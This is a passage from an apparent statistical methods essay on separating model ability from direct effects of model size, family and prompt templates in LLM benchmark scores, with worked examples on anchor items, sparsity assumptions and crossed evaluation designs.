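To see exactly what is missing, take the ability equation $\theta_i=\delta x_i+\zeta_i$ and require the remainder $\zeta_i$ to be uncorrelated with $x_i$. This requirement costs nothing, because we can always split ability this way by regressing it on the feature. Writing $\tau_j$ for the total effect, we get

$$\eta_{ij}=\mu_j+\tau_jx_i+\lambda_j\zeta_i,\qquad \tau_j=\beta_j+\lambda_j\delta.$$

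*Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) uses the linear version of this model to find which of several thousand genes are more or less active in, say, people with a lung disease. Hidden laboratory conditions also affect many genes and may differ between patients and controls. The paper's argument, applied to benchmark percentages, is as follows.

If we regress each benchmark's scores on the feature, the slope is the total effect $\tau_j$, because $\zeta_i$ is uncorrelated with the feature. The residuals are $\lambda_j\zeta_i$ plus noise, so we can estimate the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks' residuals, as in the earlier example with three benchmarks. The result is unique up to scale (and rotation, if there are several abilities). We can then use the loadings to estimate a model's $\zeta_i$ from its residuals, accurately if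 there are many items and roughly if there are few.

With one ability, one feature and $q$ benchmarks, we have $q$ known total effects and $q+1$ remaining unknowns, which are the $q$ direct effects and $\delta$. Each additional benchmark adds one equation and one unknown. Adding models makes the estimates of the total effects more precise but adds no equation. A swap by $a$ raises $\delta$ by $a$ and leaves all the total effects and all the $\zeta_i$ unchanged, so it changes nothing that the scores determine.

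Here is an invented example with four benchmarks. Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of model size, so an increase of one unit in $x$ means a model ten times larger. The last three columns give the direct effects, $\tau_j-\lambda_j\delta$, for three values of $\delta$.

| Benchmark | Loading | Total effect | Direct effect if $\delta=0$ | if $\delta=0.8$ | if $\delta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
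| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.075 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

If $\delta=0$, large models are no more capable than small ones, and size raises all four scores directly. If $\delta=0.8$, a tenfold increase in size goes with 0.8 more ability, and size directly raises only the Benchmark 4 score. If $\delta=0.95$, size has no direct effect on Benchmark 4 and directly lowers the other three scores. Even $\delta=-1$ is possible. Large models would then be less capable, but direct effects of 1.8, 1.8, 0.9 and 3.9 would more than offset the difference.

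The scores fit equally well in every column. Most people would probably pick 0.8, because three benchmarks with no direct effect and one with a small effect make a simple explanation. They may well be right, but that choice assumes that most benchmarks have no direct effect.

The table does contain some information about the direct effects. Dividing each total effect by its loading gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. The swap lowers all four ratios of direct effect to loading by the same amount, so the differences between them are identified. Whatever $\delta$ is, Benchmark 4 favors large models by 0.15 units of ability more than the others do. In the Rasch case, where all loadings are equal, this reduces to comparing the direct effects of two items. Wallin and Huang warn against reading too much into such comparisons. A difference between two items doesn't show which one has a direct effect, and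 agreement doesn't show that either is free of them. Benchmarks 1 to 3 may have no direct effects, or they may all have direct effects proportional to their loadings. Wang and colleagues find that this proportional part can't be identified.

Some researchers make only comparisons that the swap can't affect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) studies benchmarks translated into several languages. It calls matching the languages on ability "ill-defined", because language itself affects models' overall performance, and instead checks whether items come in the same order in every language. The swap can't affect this check, at least when items are ordered by difficulty. An item's difficulty in a language is minus its intercept in that language (including the direct effect), divided by its loading. A swap by $a$ therefore raises every difficulty in that language by $a$,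 which preserves their order.

### Total or direct effect?

Which effect we need depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs the total effect, which is how much better large models score, whatever the route. Someone checking a benchmark for bias towards large models needs the direct effect, and someone asking whether large models are more capable needs $\delta$. We can estimate only the total effect from the scores alone, and even that estimate describes an association, not the effect of size itself.

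In genetics, researchers usually want the direct effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of two machines, one measuring the treated samples and the other the controls. If the first machine gives higher readings, the total effect of the treatment will include the difference between the machines. Geneticists want to remove this hidden factor. In benchmarking, the hidden factor is the ability we want to measure, so discarding it to get clean direct effects would defeat the purpose of the evaluation.

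A feature can have a direct effect even when its total effect is near zero. For example, a benchmark with loading 1 and a direct effect of −0.5 has a total effect of zero if $\delta=0.5$. Wang and colleagues found cases like this in a study of gene activity in men and women, where most total effects were very small but some genes showed significant differences after adjustment for hidden factors.

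### Small, zero and perfect correlation

The split is not unique however strongly the feature and ability are correlated, even if the true correlation is zero. If $x$ and $\zeta$ both have variance 1, the correlation between size and ability in the four-benchmark example is 0 for $\delta=0$, about 0.62 for $\delta=0.8$ and about 0.69 for $\delta=0.95$. By choosing $a$, we can get any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 without changing the fit, so we can't tell from the scores whether the feature and ability are correlated at all.

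Assuming zero correlation means setting $\delta=0, which treats every total effect as a direct effect. An evaluator who made the feature uncorrelated with ability by design has good reason to do this. Otherwise, $\delta=0$ is as much an assumption as $\delta=0.8$, although software often makes it by default and it is easy to overlook. The resulting error in each direct effect is $\lambda_j\delta$, so it shrinks with the true $\delta$. If the true $\delta$ is 0.1, the direct effect on Benchmark 4 will be off by 0.2. But the evaluator needs evidence other than the scores to know that $\delta$ is small.

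Miller and Carter (2020), in *Inference in generalized bilinear models*, model genomic data using observed features and hidden factors, and explicitly require the two to be uncorrelated so that each parameter has a unique value. This is a reasonable convention when the hidden factors represent disturbances such as differences between laboratory batches. Applied to model size and ability, it would mean assuming that large models are on average no more capable than small ones, which hardly anyone believes.

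At the other extreme, a feature may predict ability perfectly. Then $\zeta_i=0$ for every model and the equation reduces to $\eta_{ij}=\mu_j+\tau_jx_i$. The residuals no longer contain any shared variation from which to estimate the loadings, so we can't recover those either. Any loadings will fit if the direct effects compensate. Ouyang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each ability varies in ways the features don't predict. But it could easily arise in practice. *Sloth* gives models from one family identical skills if they have the same size and training data, so an analyst who added direct effects to it and fitted it to a single family couldn't recover the loadings.

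### When the ranking reverses

The unknown $\delta$ would matter less if it affected only the interpretation of the benchmarks. But it can also change which of two models we call more capable. (The following calculation is a direct consequence of the equations above, not a result from the papers cited.)

Compare a large and a small model whose $x$ differs by 1, and suppose that the large one's $\zeta$ is 0.5 lower. The difference in ability is

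$$\theta_{\text{large}}-\theta_{\text{small}}=\delta-0.5.$$

The small model is ahead by 0.5 when $\delta=0$. The large model is ahead by 0.3 when $\delta=0.8$ and by 0.45 when $\delta=0.95$. The order changes at $\delta=0.5$.

The predicted scores are the same in all of these cases. On each benchmark, the large model's index exceeds the small model's by $\tau_j-0.5\lambda_j$, which is 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.9. The large model therefore leads on all four benchmarks, but if $\delta$ is below 0.5, it is the less capable of the two and its lead comes from direct effects of size.

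The difference in ability between two models is $\delta$ times their difference in $x$, plus their difference in $\zeta$. When two models have the same $x$, the $\delta$ term disappears, so we can still compare models of equal size. If the equation contains several features, the models have to match on all of them. Comparisons between models of nearly equal size are also fairly safe. For example, if the sizes differ by 0.1 and the larger model's $\zeta$ is lower by 0.5, the larger model has higher ability only if $\delta$ exceeds 5.

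Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, found many reversals in real data when they accounted for a known feature, the model family (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi). They first estimated every model's capabilities without using the family labels. They then held those estimates fixed and calculated how much each item favored each family. They kept the half of the items with the smallest family effects and rescored the models, using weights that preserved the mix of subjects and difficulty. To avoid circularity, they chose the items using models from one group of owners and scored models from another group.

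On MMLU-Pro, 47.1% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed places, compared with typically 18.5% for random selections of items with the same size and mix. On three other benchmarks, 30.9 to 42.1% of such pairs changed places, again far more than with random selections. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, no more pairs changed places than with random selections. The overall rankings barely changed, as only 2.5 to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed.

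We can see from these numbers that small leads are fragile, but not which order is correct. Zheng and Yang settle the split by estimating capability first, so if a family does better on all items in proportion to their loadings, the advantage counts as capability. They require the family effects on each item to add up to zero, but this doesn't rule out the swap, because we can give each family its own $a$, and if these add up to zero, the new family effects do too. The method of estimating capability also affected the results. When they replaced their approximation with a directly fitted logistic model, the excess over random selections on the four affected benchmarks fell from between 16.9 and 28.6 points to between 7.5 and 23.1. They don't claim that the items they kept measure capability any better than the full benchmark.

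### The mirror case: sensitivity to prompts

So far the feature has belonged to the model, and benchmarks have differed in how strongly it affects them. With prompts it is the other way round, because the feature belongs to the prompt and models differ in how strongly they react. Treat each combination of item and template as a separate column $k$ of the table. Let $z_k$ be 1 if the prompt demands strict JSON and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s_i$ be model $i$'s own sensitivity, meaning the effect of the demand on that model compared with the average model. Then

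$$\eta_{ik}=\mu_k+\lambda_k\theta_i+s_iz_k.$$

The intercept $\mu_k$ takes care of the average effect. Now choose any number $c$, add $c\,z_k$ to every loading and subtract $c\,\theta_i$ from every sensitivity:

$$(\lambda_k+c\,z_k)\,\theta_i+(s_i-c\,\theta_i)\,z_k=\lambda_k\theta_i+s_iz_k.$$

Again, the predictions do not change. This follows from simple algebra, not from the cited literature. So if capable models cope better with strict JSON, two explanations fit the scores equally well. Either the JSON requirement makes items depend more on ability, or capable models happen to be less sensitive to it.

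Suppose a strong model has ability 1 and a weak one ability 0. On a plain prompt, their log odds of success are 1 and 0. Under strict JSON they are 0.9 and −0.6, so the JSON requirement lowers the strong model's log odds by 0.1 and the weak one's by 0.6. Two explanations fit all four values exactly. In one, the item's loading rises from 1 to 1.5 and its intercept falls from 0 to −0.6, with both models equally sensitive to the requirement. In the other, the loading stays at 1, the intercept falls to −0.35, and the strong and weak models have sensitivities of 0.25 and −0.25.

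The accounting is the same as before, with the roles of models and benchmarks reversed. We write each loading as $\lambda_k=\kappa z_k+v_k$, with $v_k$ uncorrelated with $z_k$. The scores determine each model's total sensitivity, $s_i+\kappa\theta_i$, but for $m$ models this gives only $m$ numbers for $m+1$ unknowns. Two models of equal ability can be ranked by their own sensitivity, because $\kappa\theta_i$ is the same for both. For models of different ability, the order may depend on $\kappa$. This version of the swap doesn't change the ranking by ability, but it changes how much of a model's success under strict JSON we attribute to its ability.

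Miller and Carter also require the loadings to be uncorrelated with the observed features of the columns, which sets $\kappa=0$. *Stochastic gradient descent estimation of generalized matrix factorization models* (2024) imposes the same two conditions. One can instead assume that each item has the same loading under every template, which also fixes $c$.

Studies of prompt sensitivity often make an assumption of this kind without stating it. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) relates five models' failure rates to the logarithm of prompt length, giving each model its own starting level and slope. The average slope is 0.118, and the variance of the slopes between models is 0.006, which the paper describes as very small. That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08, or two-thirds of the average slope, so the models may differ more than that description suggests, although an estimate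 from only five models is rough. The equation contains no loadings, so it treats long and short prompts as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. If long prompts separate them better, the models will appear to differ in their sensitivity to length.

Ability can also affect simpler measures of sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares 50 open models from six families and finds that no family is consistently the least sensitive. It checks its measure against output consistency, the share of items on which a model gives the same answer under different templates. The ceiling effect described earlier also applies to consistency, so two models with identical sensitivities in log odds can differ in consistency because the items are easier for one of them.

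## Assumptions that make the split unique

To make the split unique, we need a value for $\delta$, the difference in ability that goes with one unit of the feature. Every direct effect then follows from $\beta_j=\tau_j-\lambda_j\delta$. We can either assume a value for $\delta$ or assume something about the direct effects that is true for only one value of $\delta$.

### Feature and ability are uncorrelated

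If the feature is uncorrelated with ability, $\delta=0$ and each total effect equals the corresponding direct effect. Estimation is also easier, because Ouyang and colleagues' bound on the average squared error of the estimated direct effects becomes tighter by a factor roughly equal to the number of features, and its proof needs fewer technical conditions.

The assumption that ability is uncorrelated with the known features is hard to believe for model size, but an evaluator can make it true for prompts by assigning them at random. Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns template A to 24 of 48 models and template B to the other 24. The models' abilities can't influence the assignment, so any correlation between template and ability is due to chance. With so few models, the difference in average ability between the two halves still has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/24+1/24}\approx0.29$ standard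 deviations, and whatever difference occurs enters every direct effect, multiplied by the item's loading. Running all 48 models under both templates removes this error, because the same models are then on both sides of the comparison.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, point out that a randomized treatment may affect the latent variable, affect individual test items directly, or do both. Suppose the two templates differ in whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning. Randomization shows that the request improved scores, but not whether it raised ability. If "ability" means a fixed property of the trained model, a prompt can't change it, so $\delta=0$ by definition and the whole improvement is a direct effect. If it means what the model can do with the prompt it was given, $\delta$ may be well above zero even in a perfect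 experiment. The analyst can use either definition but has to choose one.

The same point matters more for model size. A laboratory could, at great expense, randomly choose the size of each of its next models. It could then use the scores to estimate the causal effect of size, free of differences in data quality or staff. But larger models may well be more capable, so randomizing size would not ensure that $\delta$ is zero, and the laboratory would still not know how much of the effect came from a change in ability.

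An analyst can test whether $\delta$ is zero only by making another assumption that fixes its value. Wang and colleagues provide such a test for gene studies, and it rejects $\delta = 0$ in all three of their datasets.

### Anchor items

An anchor item is one that the analyst assumes in advance to have no direct effect of the feature. (An anchor benchmark, which measures only one ability, may still have direct effects.) If item $a$ is an anchor, then $\beta_a=0$, so $\tau_a=\lambda_a\delta$ and

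$$\delta=\frac{\tau_a}{\lambda_a}.$$

In the four-benchmark example, the loadings are 1, 1, 0.5 and 2, and the total effects of a tenfold increase in size are 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.9. With Benchmark 1 as the anchor, $\delta=0.8/1=0.8$, and the direct effects on the other three are $0.8-0.8=0$, $0.4-0.5\times0.8=0$ and $1.9-2\times0.8=0.3$. Using Benchmark 2 or 3 as the anchor would give the same result. With Benchmark 4 as the anchor, $\delta=1.9/2=0.95$, and the other three appear to put large models at a disadvantage.

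A wrong anchor leaves the fit unchanged, so the error can't be detected from the scores. In Wallin and Huang's five-item example, anchoring on the fifth item would make the three unaffected items look biased against the second group. If the anchor has a true direct effect $b$, the estimate of $\delta$ is off by $b/\lambda_a$ and every other direct effect is off by $-\lambda_jb/\lambda_a$. Both errors shrink as the anchor's loading $\lambda_a$ grows, so it is better to choose anchors with high loadings. An overlooked direct effect of 0.1 shifts the estimate of $\delta$ by 0.2 if the anchor's loading is 0.5, and by 0.05 if it is 2.

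With several abilities, we need at least as many anchors with linearly independent loadings as there are abilities. Suppose the abilities are mathematics and coding. An anchor with loadings 1 and 0.5 and another with loadings 2 and 1 are no better than a single anchor, because the second equation is twice the first.

Geneticists use the same device with negative controls, which are genes that they know the treatment or disease can't affect. If a negative control's activity differs between patients and healthy people, a hidden factor such as laboratory conditions must be responsible, and the difference shows how strongly that factor is associated with the disease. Wang and colleagues prove that the direct effects on all other genes are identified if there are at least as many negative controls as hidden factors and the controls' loadings satisfy the requirement just described. The same mathematics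 applies to benchmarks, with ability as the hidden factor.

Extra anchors make the estimate more precise and partially check whether the anchors are valid. If an analyst had chosen both Benchmark 1 and Benchmark 4, their ratios of 0.8 and 0.95 would differ, and enough data would show that at least one of them was not a valid anchor. Matching ratios are weaker evidence that the anchors are valid, because all the anchors may have direct effects in proportion to their loadings.

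Good anchors are hard to find in model evaluation. People who write school tests can argue from a question's content that it treats all groups alike. An anchor for model size would be an item on which size affects the score only through ability, and few people could confidently identify one. An evaluator can sometimes create an anchor for features of the answer format by having people grade the content of the answers to some items, so that a grading program's failure to parse an answer can't lower those scores. The required format may still make the model worse at solving the problem, so even these items may have direct effects.

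Many analysts use the data to choose the anchors instead. The usual method, purification, starts by treating all items as anchors, estimates the direct effects, drops the items with large effects, and repeats with the rest. Zheng and Yang ran three rounds of this to find items with small effects of model family. According to Chen and colleagues, the result can depend on the starting set and on the order in which items leave or enter it. Several affected items can also distort the ability scale enough to hide one another and make unaffected items look biased. The procedure may settle on a stable but wrong set of anchors.

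*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a study of safety prompts in ten languages, tested its anchor selection with a simulation that other evaluators could copy. It simulated responses from 61 model configurations to 315 prompts, planted direct effects in a known share of the prompts, and counted how many of the 40 selected anchors were affected. In two of the conditions, the planted effects all had a magnitude of 0.46, the median in the real data. Such a simulation shows how well the selection works if direct effects follow an assumed pattern, but it doesn't show whether the real effects follow that pattern.

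### The feature acts only through ability

*Sloth* and the latent variable framework of Cai and colleagues assume that size has no direct effect on any benchmark. Every benchmark is then an anchor, and $\tau_j=\lambda_j\delta$ for all of them. With four benchmarks, this gives four equations for one unknown, $\delta$.

The surplus makes the assumption testable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that if a variable is related to the items only through a single latent factor, then the difference it makes to each item, divided by the item's loading, must be the same for all items. In the example, Benchmark 4 has a higher ratio than the others, so we could reject the assumption if we had enough models to rule out sampling error.

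Their result applies to any variable, whether or not it causes anything. An evaluator can therefore run the test on model size without removing the influence of data quality or other factors correlated with size. If all of these act only through ability, the ratios will still be equal. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to a questionnaire on life satisfaction and found strong evidence that its items did not relate to later mortality through a single factor. They emphasize that a one-factor model can fit the correlations between items perfectly well even then.

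Equal ratios can't rule out proportional direct effects, and unequal ratios are ambiguous too. Benchmark 4 might require a second ability, such as keeping track of a long document, that large models have more of. If no other benchmark requires that ability, its contribution of 0.3 can't be distinguished from a direct effect of size. Whether to call it bias or skill depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

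The assumption that a prompt template affects scores only through ability is usually a poor one. Phi-4's accuracy collapsed under the JSON template because Mehta's grading program couldn't read most of its answers, and there is no reason to expect such failures to be rarer on items with low loadings. An analyst who made this assumption would have to conclude that Phi-4 had become far less capable.

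### Most direct effects are zero

Assuming that most items have no direct effect can be enough to make the split unique, even if we can't say which items they are. Suppose two values of $\delta$ each leave more than half of the items without a direct effect. These two groups of items must overlap, so at least one item has no direct effect under either value. For that item, $\tau_j=\lambda_j\delta$ in both cases, so the two values of $\delta$ must be the same as long as its loading $\lambda_j$ isn't zero.

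Wang and colleagues apply this argument to genes, again with hidden laboratory conditions in place of ability. With several hidden factors, the overlap must contain more items, so the argument allows slightly fewer affected genes. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020) covers the reverse case, with many treatments and a single outcome, and assumes that fewer than half of the confounded treatments have any effect.

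In the four-benchmark example, $\delta=0.8$ leaves three benchmarks without a direct effect, and every other value leaves at most one. But counting zeros this way requires exact values, and noise in real data makes every estimated direct effect differ from zero. Chen and colleagues note that a full search for the solution with the most zeros would have to compare on the order of $2^J$ models for $J$ items.

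They therefore replace the count with a sum. Among all the splits that fit equally well, they choose the one with the smallest total of absolute direct effects. Ouyang and colleagues extend this to several abilities and features. For one of each, their condition is that the true direct effects satisfy

$$\sum_j|\beta_j|<\sum_j|\beta_j-a\lambda_j|\qquad\text{for every }a\neq0.$$

That is, any swap between ability and direct effects must increase the sum. The table shows the sum for several values of $\delta$, first for the original example and then for a version where Benchmark 4 has a loading of 3 and a total effect of 2.7.

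| $\delta$ | Sum, original example | Sum, Benchmark 4 changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | **0.3** | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | **0.25** |
| 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.525 |

In the original example the rule gives $\delta=0.8$, as we would hope. In the changed version, $\delta=0.8$ still leaves three of the four benchmarks without a direct effect, and Benchmark 4 still has an effect of $2.7-3\times0.8=0.3$. But the rule gives $\delta=0.9$, because the absolute values of the direct effects then add up to 0.25, which is less than 0.3. At 0.9, Benchmark 4 has no direct effect, and the other three have effects of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.05. If the true value is 0.8, the rule has assigned direct effects to the three benchmarks that have none and missed the effect in Benchmark 4, which favors large models.

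The reason is that loadings act as weights. Start from the true split and raise $\delta$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. Each unaffected item acquires a direct effect of size $\lambda_j\epsilon$, which increases the sum. Each item with a positive direct effect loses $\lambda_j\epsilon$, which reduces it, and each item with a negative one moves further from zero. Lowering $\delta$ reverses the roles of the positive and negative items. With positive loadings, the true split therefore has the smallest sum exactly when

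$$\sum_{\beta_j=0}\lambda_j>\left|\sum_{\beta_j>0}\lambda_j-\sum_{\beta_j<0}\lambda_j\right|.$$

The total loading of the unaffected items must exceed the difference between the total loading of the items that the feature helps and that of the items it harms. This holds in the original example ($2.5>2$) but not in the changed version ($2.5<3$). Wallin and Huang explain that the rule is equivalent to taking a weighted median of the ratios $\tau_j/\lambda_j$, with the loadings as weights.

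Ouyang and colleagues' Proposition 1 is the general form of this inequality. If $\boldsymbol\lambda_j$ holds item $j$'s loadings on all the abilities and $\beta_{js}$ is the direct effect of feature $s$, their condition holds if and only if

$$\sum_{j:\,\beta_{js}=0}|v^{\top}\boldsymbol\lambda_j|>\sum_{j:\,\beta_{js}\neq0}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_{js})\,v^{\top}\boldsymbol\lambda_j$$

for every feature $s$ and every nonzero vector $v$. The vector $v$ stands for a direction in which we could shift the abilities. Whatever mixture of mathematics and coding we try to trade against the direct effects, the unaffected items have to outweigh the net pull of the affected ones.

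The condition can hold even when most items are affected, because positive and negative effects cancel. If ten items have equal loadings and a feature helps four, harms four and has no effect on two, the rule still gives the right answer, but it fails if the feature helps six and has no effect on the other four.

If all the affected items may lean the same way, a stricter condition is needed to guarantee that the rule works. Chen and colleagues show that it is certain to work if the share of unaffected items exceeds $\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest loading divided by the smallest. This threshold is two-thirds for $\rho=2$ and about 91% for the roughly tenfold range that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found within benchmarks. The threshold covers the worst case, and the rule can work below it. In the original example, the rule works with 75% of items unaffected, although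 the fourfold range of loadings gives a threshold of 80%.

For benchmark percentages, the rule also depends on the units in which each benchmark reports its scores. If we halve the scale of Benchmark 4 in the changed example, its loading becomes 1.5 and its total effect 1.35. The ratio is still 0.9, but the benchmark now carries less weight and the rule goes back to 0.8. An analyst who rescales every benchmark to variance 1 is also choosing weights, perhaps without noticing. An unweighted median of the ratios would give 0.8 in every version of the example, but dividing by a small, uncertain loading can make a ratio very inaccurate. With right-or-wrong answers, the log odds scale fixes the units for all items.

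Wang and colleagues' estimator has a similar weakness. They regress the total effects on the loadings, treating the affected genes as outliers and limiting their influence. This gives less protection when an outlier also has an unusually large loading, as Benchmark 4 does. They mention another algorithm that handles such cases better, but its theoretical properties are harder to work out.

### From an arbitrary fit to a unique one

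Ouyang and colleagues apply the rule after fitting the model. They first maximize the likelihood with no condition on the direct effects. For each feature $s$, they then find the shift $\hat a_s$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j\left|\hat\beta_{js}-a_s^{\top}\hat{\boldsymbol\lambda}_j\right|,$$

subtract $\hat a_s^{\top}\hat{\boldsymbol\lambda}_j$ from each direct effect, and add $\hat a_s$ times the feature to the abilities. The minimization is a median regression, which standard software solves quickly. Finally they center the abilities at zero and fix the rotation.

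The final split is the same whichever of the equally good solutions the first step finds. In the original example, the best shift would be 0.8 if the first step returned the solution with $\delta=0$, and −0.15 if it returned the one with $\delta=0.95$. Chen and colleagues' version starts by treating the first item as an anchor, purely for convenience, and the second step undoes that choice.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data in which 300 to 2,000 test-takers answered 100, 300 or 500 items right or wrong. The simulations used two abilities and 5, 10 or 30 features. They varied the correlation parameter from 0 to 0.7 and set the direct effects on affected items to 0.3 or 0.5. Each feature affected five items in the sparse setting and 20% of items in the dense setting. Over 100 repetitions of each setup, the tests wrongly flagged unaffected items at a rate close to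 the intended 5%. The share of affected items detected approached 100% as the number of test-takers grew, but it was lower in the dense setting and when features and abilities were strongly correlated.

These simulations show that the method works when its assumption is true. Even in the dense setting, each feature affected only 20% of the items. Because each item measured only one ability and the affected items were next to one another, a feature could affect as many as 40% of the items for one ability. The unaffected items still outweighed the affected ones by about three to two, so the simulations don't show how badly the estimates go wrong when the affected items have the greater weight.

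They then analyzed the responses of 6,063 students in Taipei to 194 questions from the 2018 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They modeled separate abilities for mathematics, reading and science. Each student answered only some of the questions, so 86% of the table of responses was empty. The known features were gender and eight characteristics of the school, such as whether it was public.

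After a correction for testing many questions at once, gender had a significant direct effect on answers to ten questions, with two in mathematics, one in reading and seven in science. Seven of the ten favored boys. The widest gap in raw results was on a question about the extinction of the dinosaurs, which 50% of boys and 36% of girls answered correctly. Of two questions about comparing light bulbs, one favored boys and the other girls. Attending a public school affected answers to six questions and living in a rural area affected answers to five, all of them in mathematics or science.

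Ouyang and colleagues also ran ordinary regressions without the abilities. These flagged far more questions for public schools but none for rural areas. So leaving out ability can both create apparent direct effects and hide them.

Only ten of the 194 questions, about 5%, showed significant direct effects. This is consistent with the assumption that most questions are unaffected, but it isn't independent evidence for it, because the method chose the split that makes the direct effects small. If every science question favored boys in proportion to its loading, the method would count this as a difference in scientific ability. Effects too small to reach significance may also be common, especially with so much of the table empty. The result does show that most of the questions imply a similar difference between boys and girls.

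### Does a prompt leave most items alone?

This assumption suits school tests best. Chen and colleagues justify it by noting that experts review the few flagged questions and then revise or remove them, which is practical only if most questions are fine. A prompt template, by contrast, applies to every question. Karmakar and Chatterjee, for example, changed the instruction on every question in the reasoning tasks from answering with only a letter to thinking step by step first.

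A template in every prompt could still make little difference to most answers. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compared individual answers before and after an automated search for a better prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, 31 of 393 MMLU answers went from wrong to right and 23 went from right to wrong, while the other 86% kept the same grade. Both the small share of changes and their near balance are encouraging for the absolute-sum rule. But a template can have a direct effect on an item without changing its grade. For example, a template that lowers the log odds of every item by 0.5 will leave most easy items right and most hard items wrong.

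Other changes clearly affect most items. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), switching between multiple-choice and free-form answers moved accuracy by 64 points. Each item can change accuracy by at most its own share of the benchmark, so the switch must have affected at least 64% of the items. Using the wrong chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average, and by 8 to 10 points on questions that require combining two facts. An average loss of 5 points could come from a few items or from all of them, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether sparsity holds.

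The language of the prompt is a better-studied case. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested translated items for direct effects relative to English. On average, it found significant effects in 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. These percentages depend on the anchors used to align the languages, so they are an imperfect test of sparsity. But they make it risky to assume that two-thirds of the items are unaffected, let alone 91%.

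The problem can look just as severe in human tests. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) found a direct effect of age on 12 of the 13 items in one test. But it estimated ability from all 13 items, so strong effects on some of them could have shifted the ability scale and produced apparent effects of the opposite sign on the rest.

The rule can give the wrong split when a prompt feature affects every item. Suppose two groups of models are equally able, but one group gets a template that lowers the log odds by 0.5 on each of three items, with loadings of 0.5, 1 and 2. The absolute values of the true direct effects sum to 1.5. The rule instead selects $\delta=-0.25$, which leaves direct effects of −0.375, −0.25 and 0, whose absolute values sum to only 0.625. The models given the bad template then appear less able, and the third item appears unaffected. Wallin and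 Huang list widespread direct effects without known anchors among the field's open problems.

It is therefore a poor default to assume that most items are unaffected by a prompt format that applies to every item. The rule can still find items on which the format has an unusual effect, because comparisons between items don't depend on $\delta$. Sparsity is more plausible for features that matter only on certain items, such as a model family's tendency to refuse medical questions in a general knowledge test. For prompt features, the evaluator can avoid relying on sparsity by giving the same model the same items in more than one format.

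## Item and prompt features in crossed and incomplete evaluations

Suppose an evaluator runs model A under template P and model B under template Q, on items of equal difficulty, and the log odds of a correct answer are 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The difference of 1.5 is the sum of A's lead in ability and P's advantage over Q. A could lead B in ability by 1.5 with equally good templates, match B with a template advantage of 1.5, or trail B by 1.0 with a template advantage of 2.5.

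Running B under P as well is enough to separate ability from the template effect. If B's log odds under P are 1.5, then P raises the log odds by 1.0 relative to Q, because B's ability is the same in both runs. Under P, A's log odds are 0.5 higher than B's, and this difference must come from ability because the template is the same.

| | Template P | Template Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.0 (predicted) |
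| Model B | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The calculation assumes that switching templates changes every model's log odds by the same amount. Running A under Q tests this assumption. If it holds, A's log odds fall by 1.0, as B's did, to 1.0. If they fall by only 0.2, to 1.8, A leads by 0.5 under P and by 1.3 under Q. If they fall to −0.2, A leads by 0.5 under P but trails by 0.7 under Q. In those last two cases the ability gap depends on the template, so it can only be reported separately for each template or as an average over both.

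### Which runs an evaluator can leave out

In a crossed design, every model answers every item under every template. If template effects are additive, the log odds are

$$\eta_{ijt}=\theta_i-b_j+g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the effect of template $t$. When we average over all items and templates and subtract one model's average from another's, every $b_j$ and $g_t$ cancels and only the difference in ability remains. This requires neither anchor items nor the assumption that most direct effects are zero.

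Evaluators have to check additivity in log odds, because the same shift in log odds changes accuracy less when accuracy is near 100%. In percentages, model A leads the other model by 6 points under template P (88% against 82%) and by 11 under template Q (73% against 62%), although switching templates changes both models' log odds by about the same amount.

A full grid isn't always necessary. Two models are linked if the evaluator has run both with the same template on the common set of items. If these links connect every model to every other, directly or through other models, the data identify all ability gaps, which is a standard property of additive models. Connecting all $m$ models and $T$ templates takes at least $m+T-1$ model-template combinations, and the other $(m-1)(T-1)$ can test additivity. For 15 models and 100 templates, 114 well-chosen combinations out of 1,500 would be enough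 to estimate the additive equation, leaving 1,386 to test it.

If the lines fall into separate groups, we can compare models only within a group. This happens when a leaderboard collects results from developers who each used their own template. A single model run under two developers' templates would connect their groups, but every comparison between the groups would then depend on how that model responds to the change of template. If the connecting model were Phi-4 and one of the templates asked for bare JSON, Phi-4's formatting failure would make the JSON template appear very hard for every model, and we would greatly overestimate the capability of the other models tested under it.

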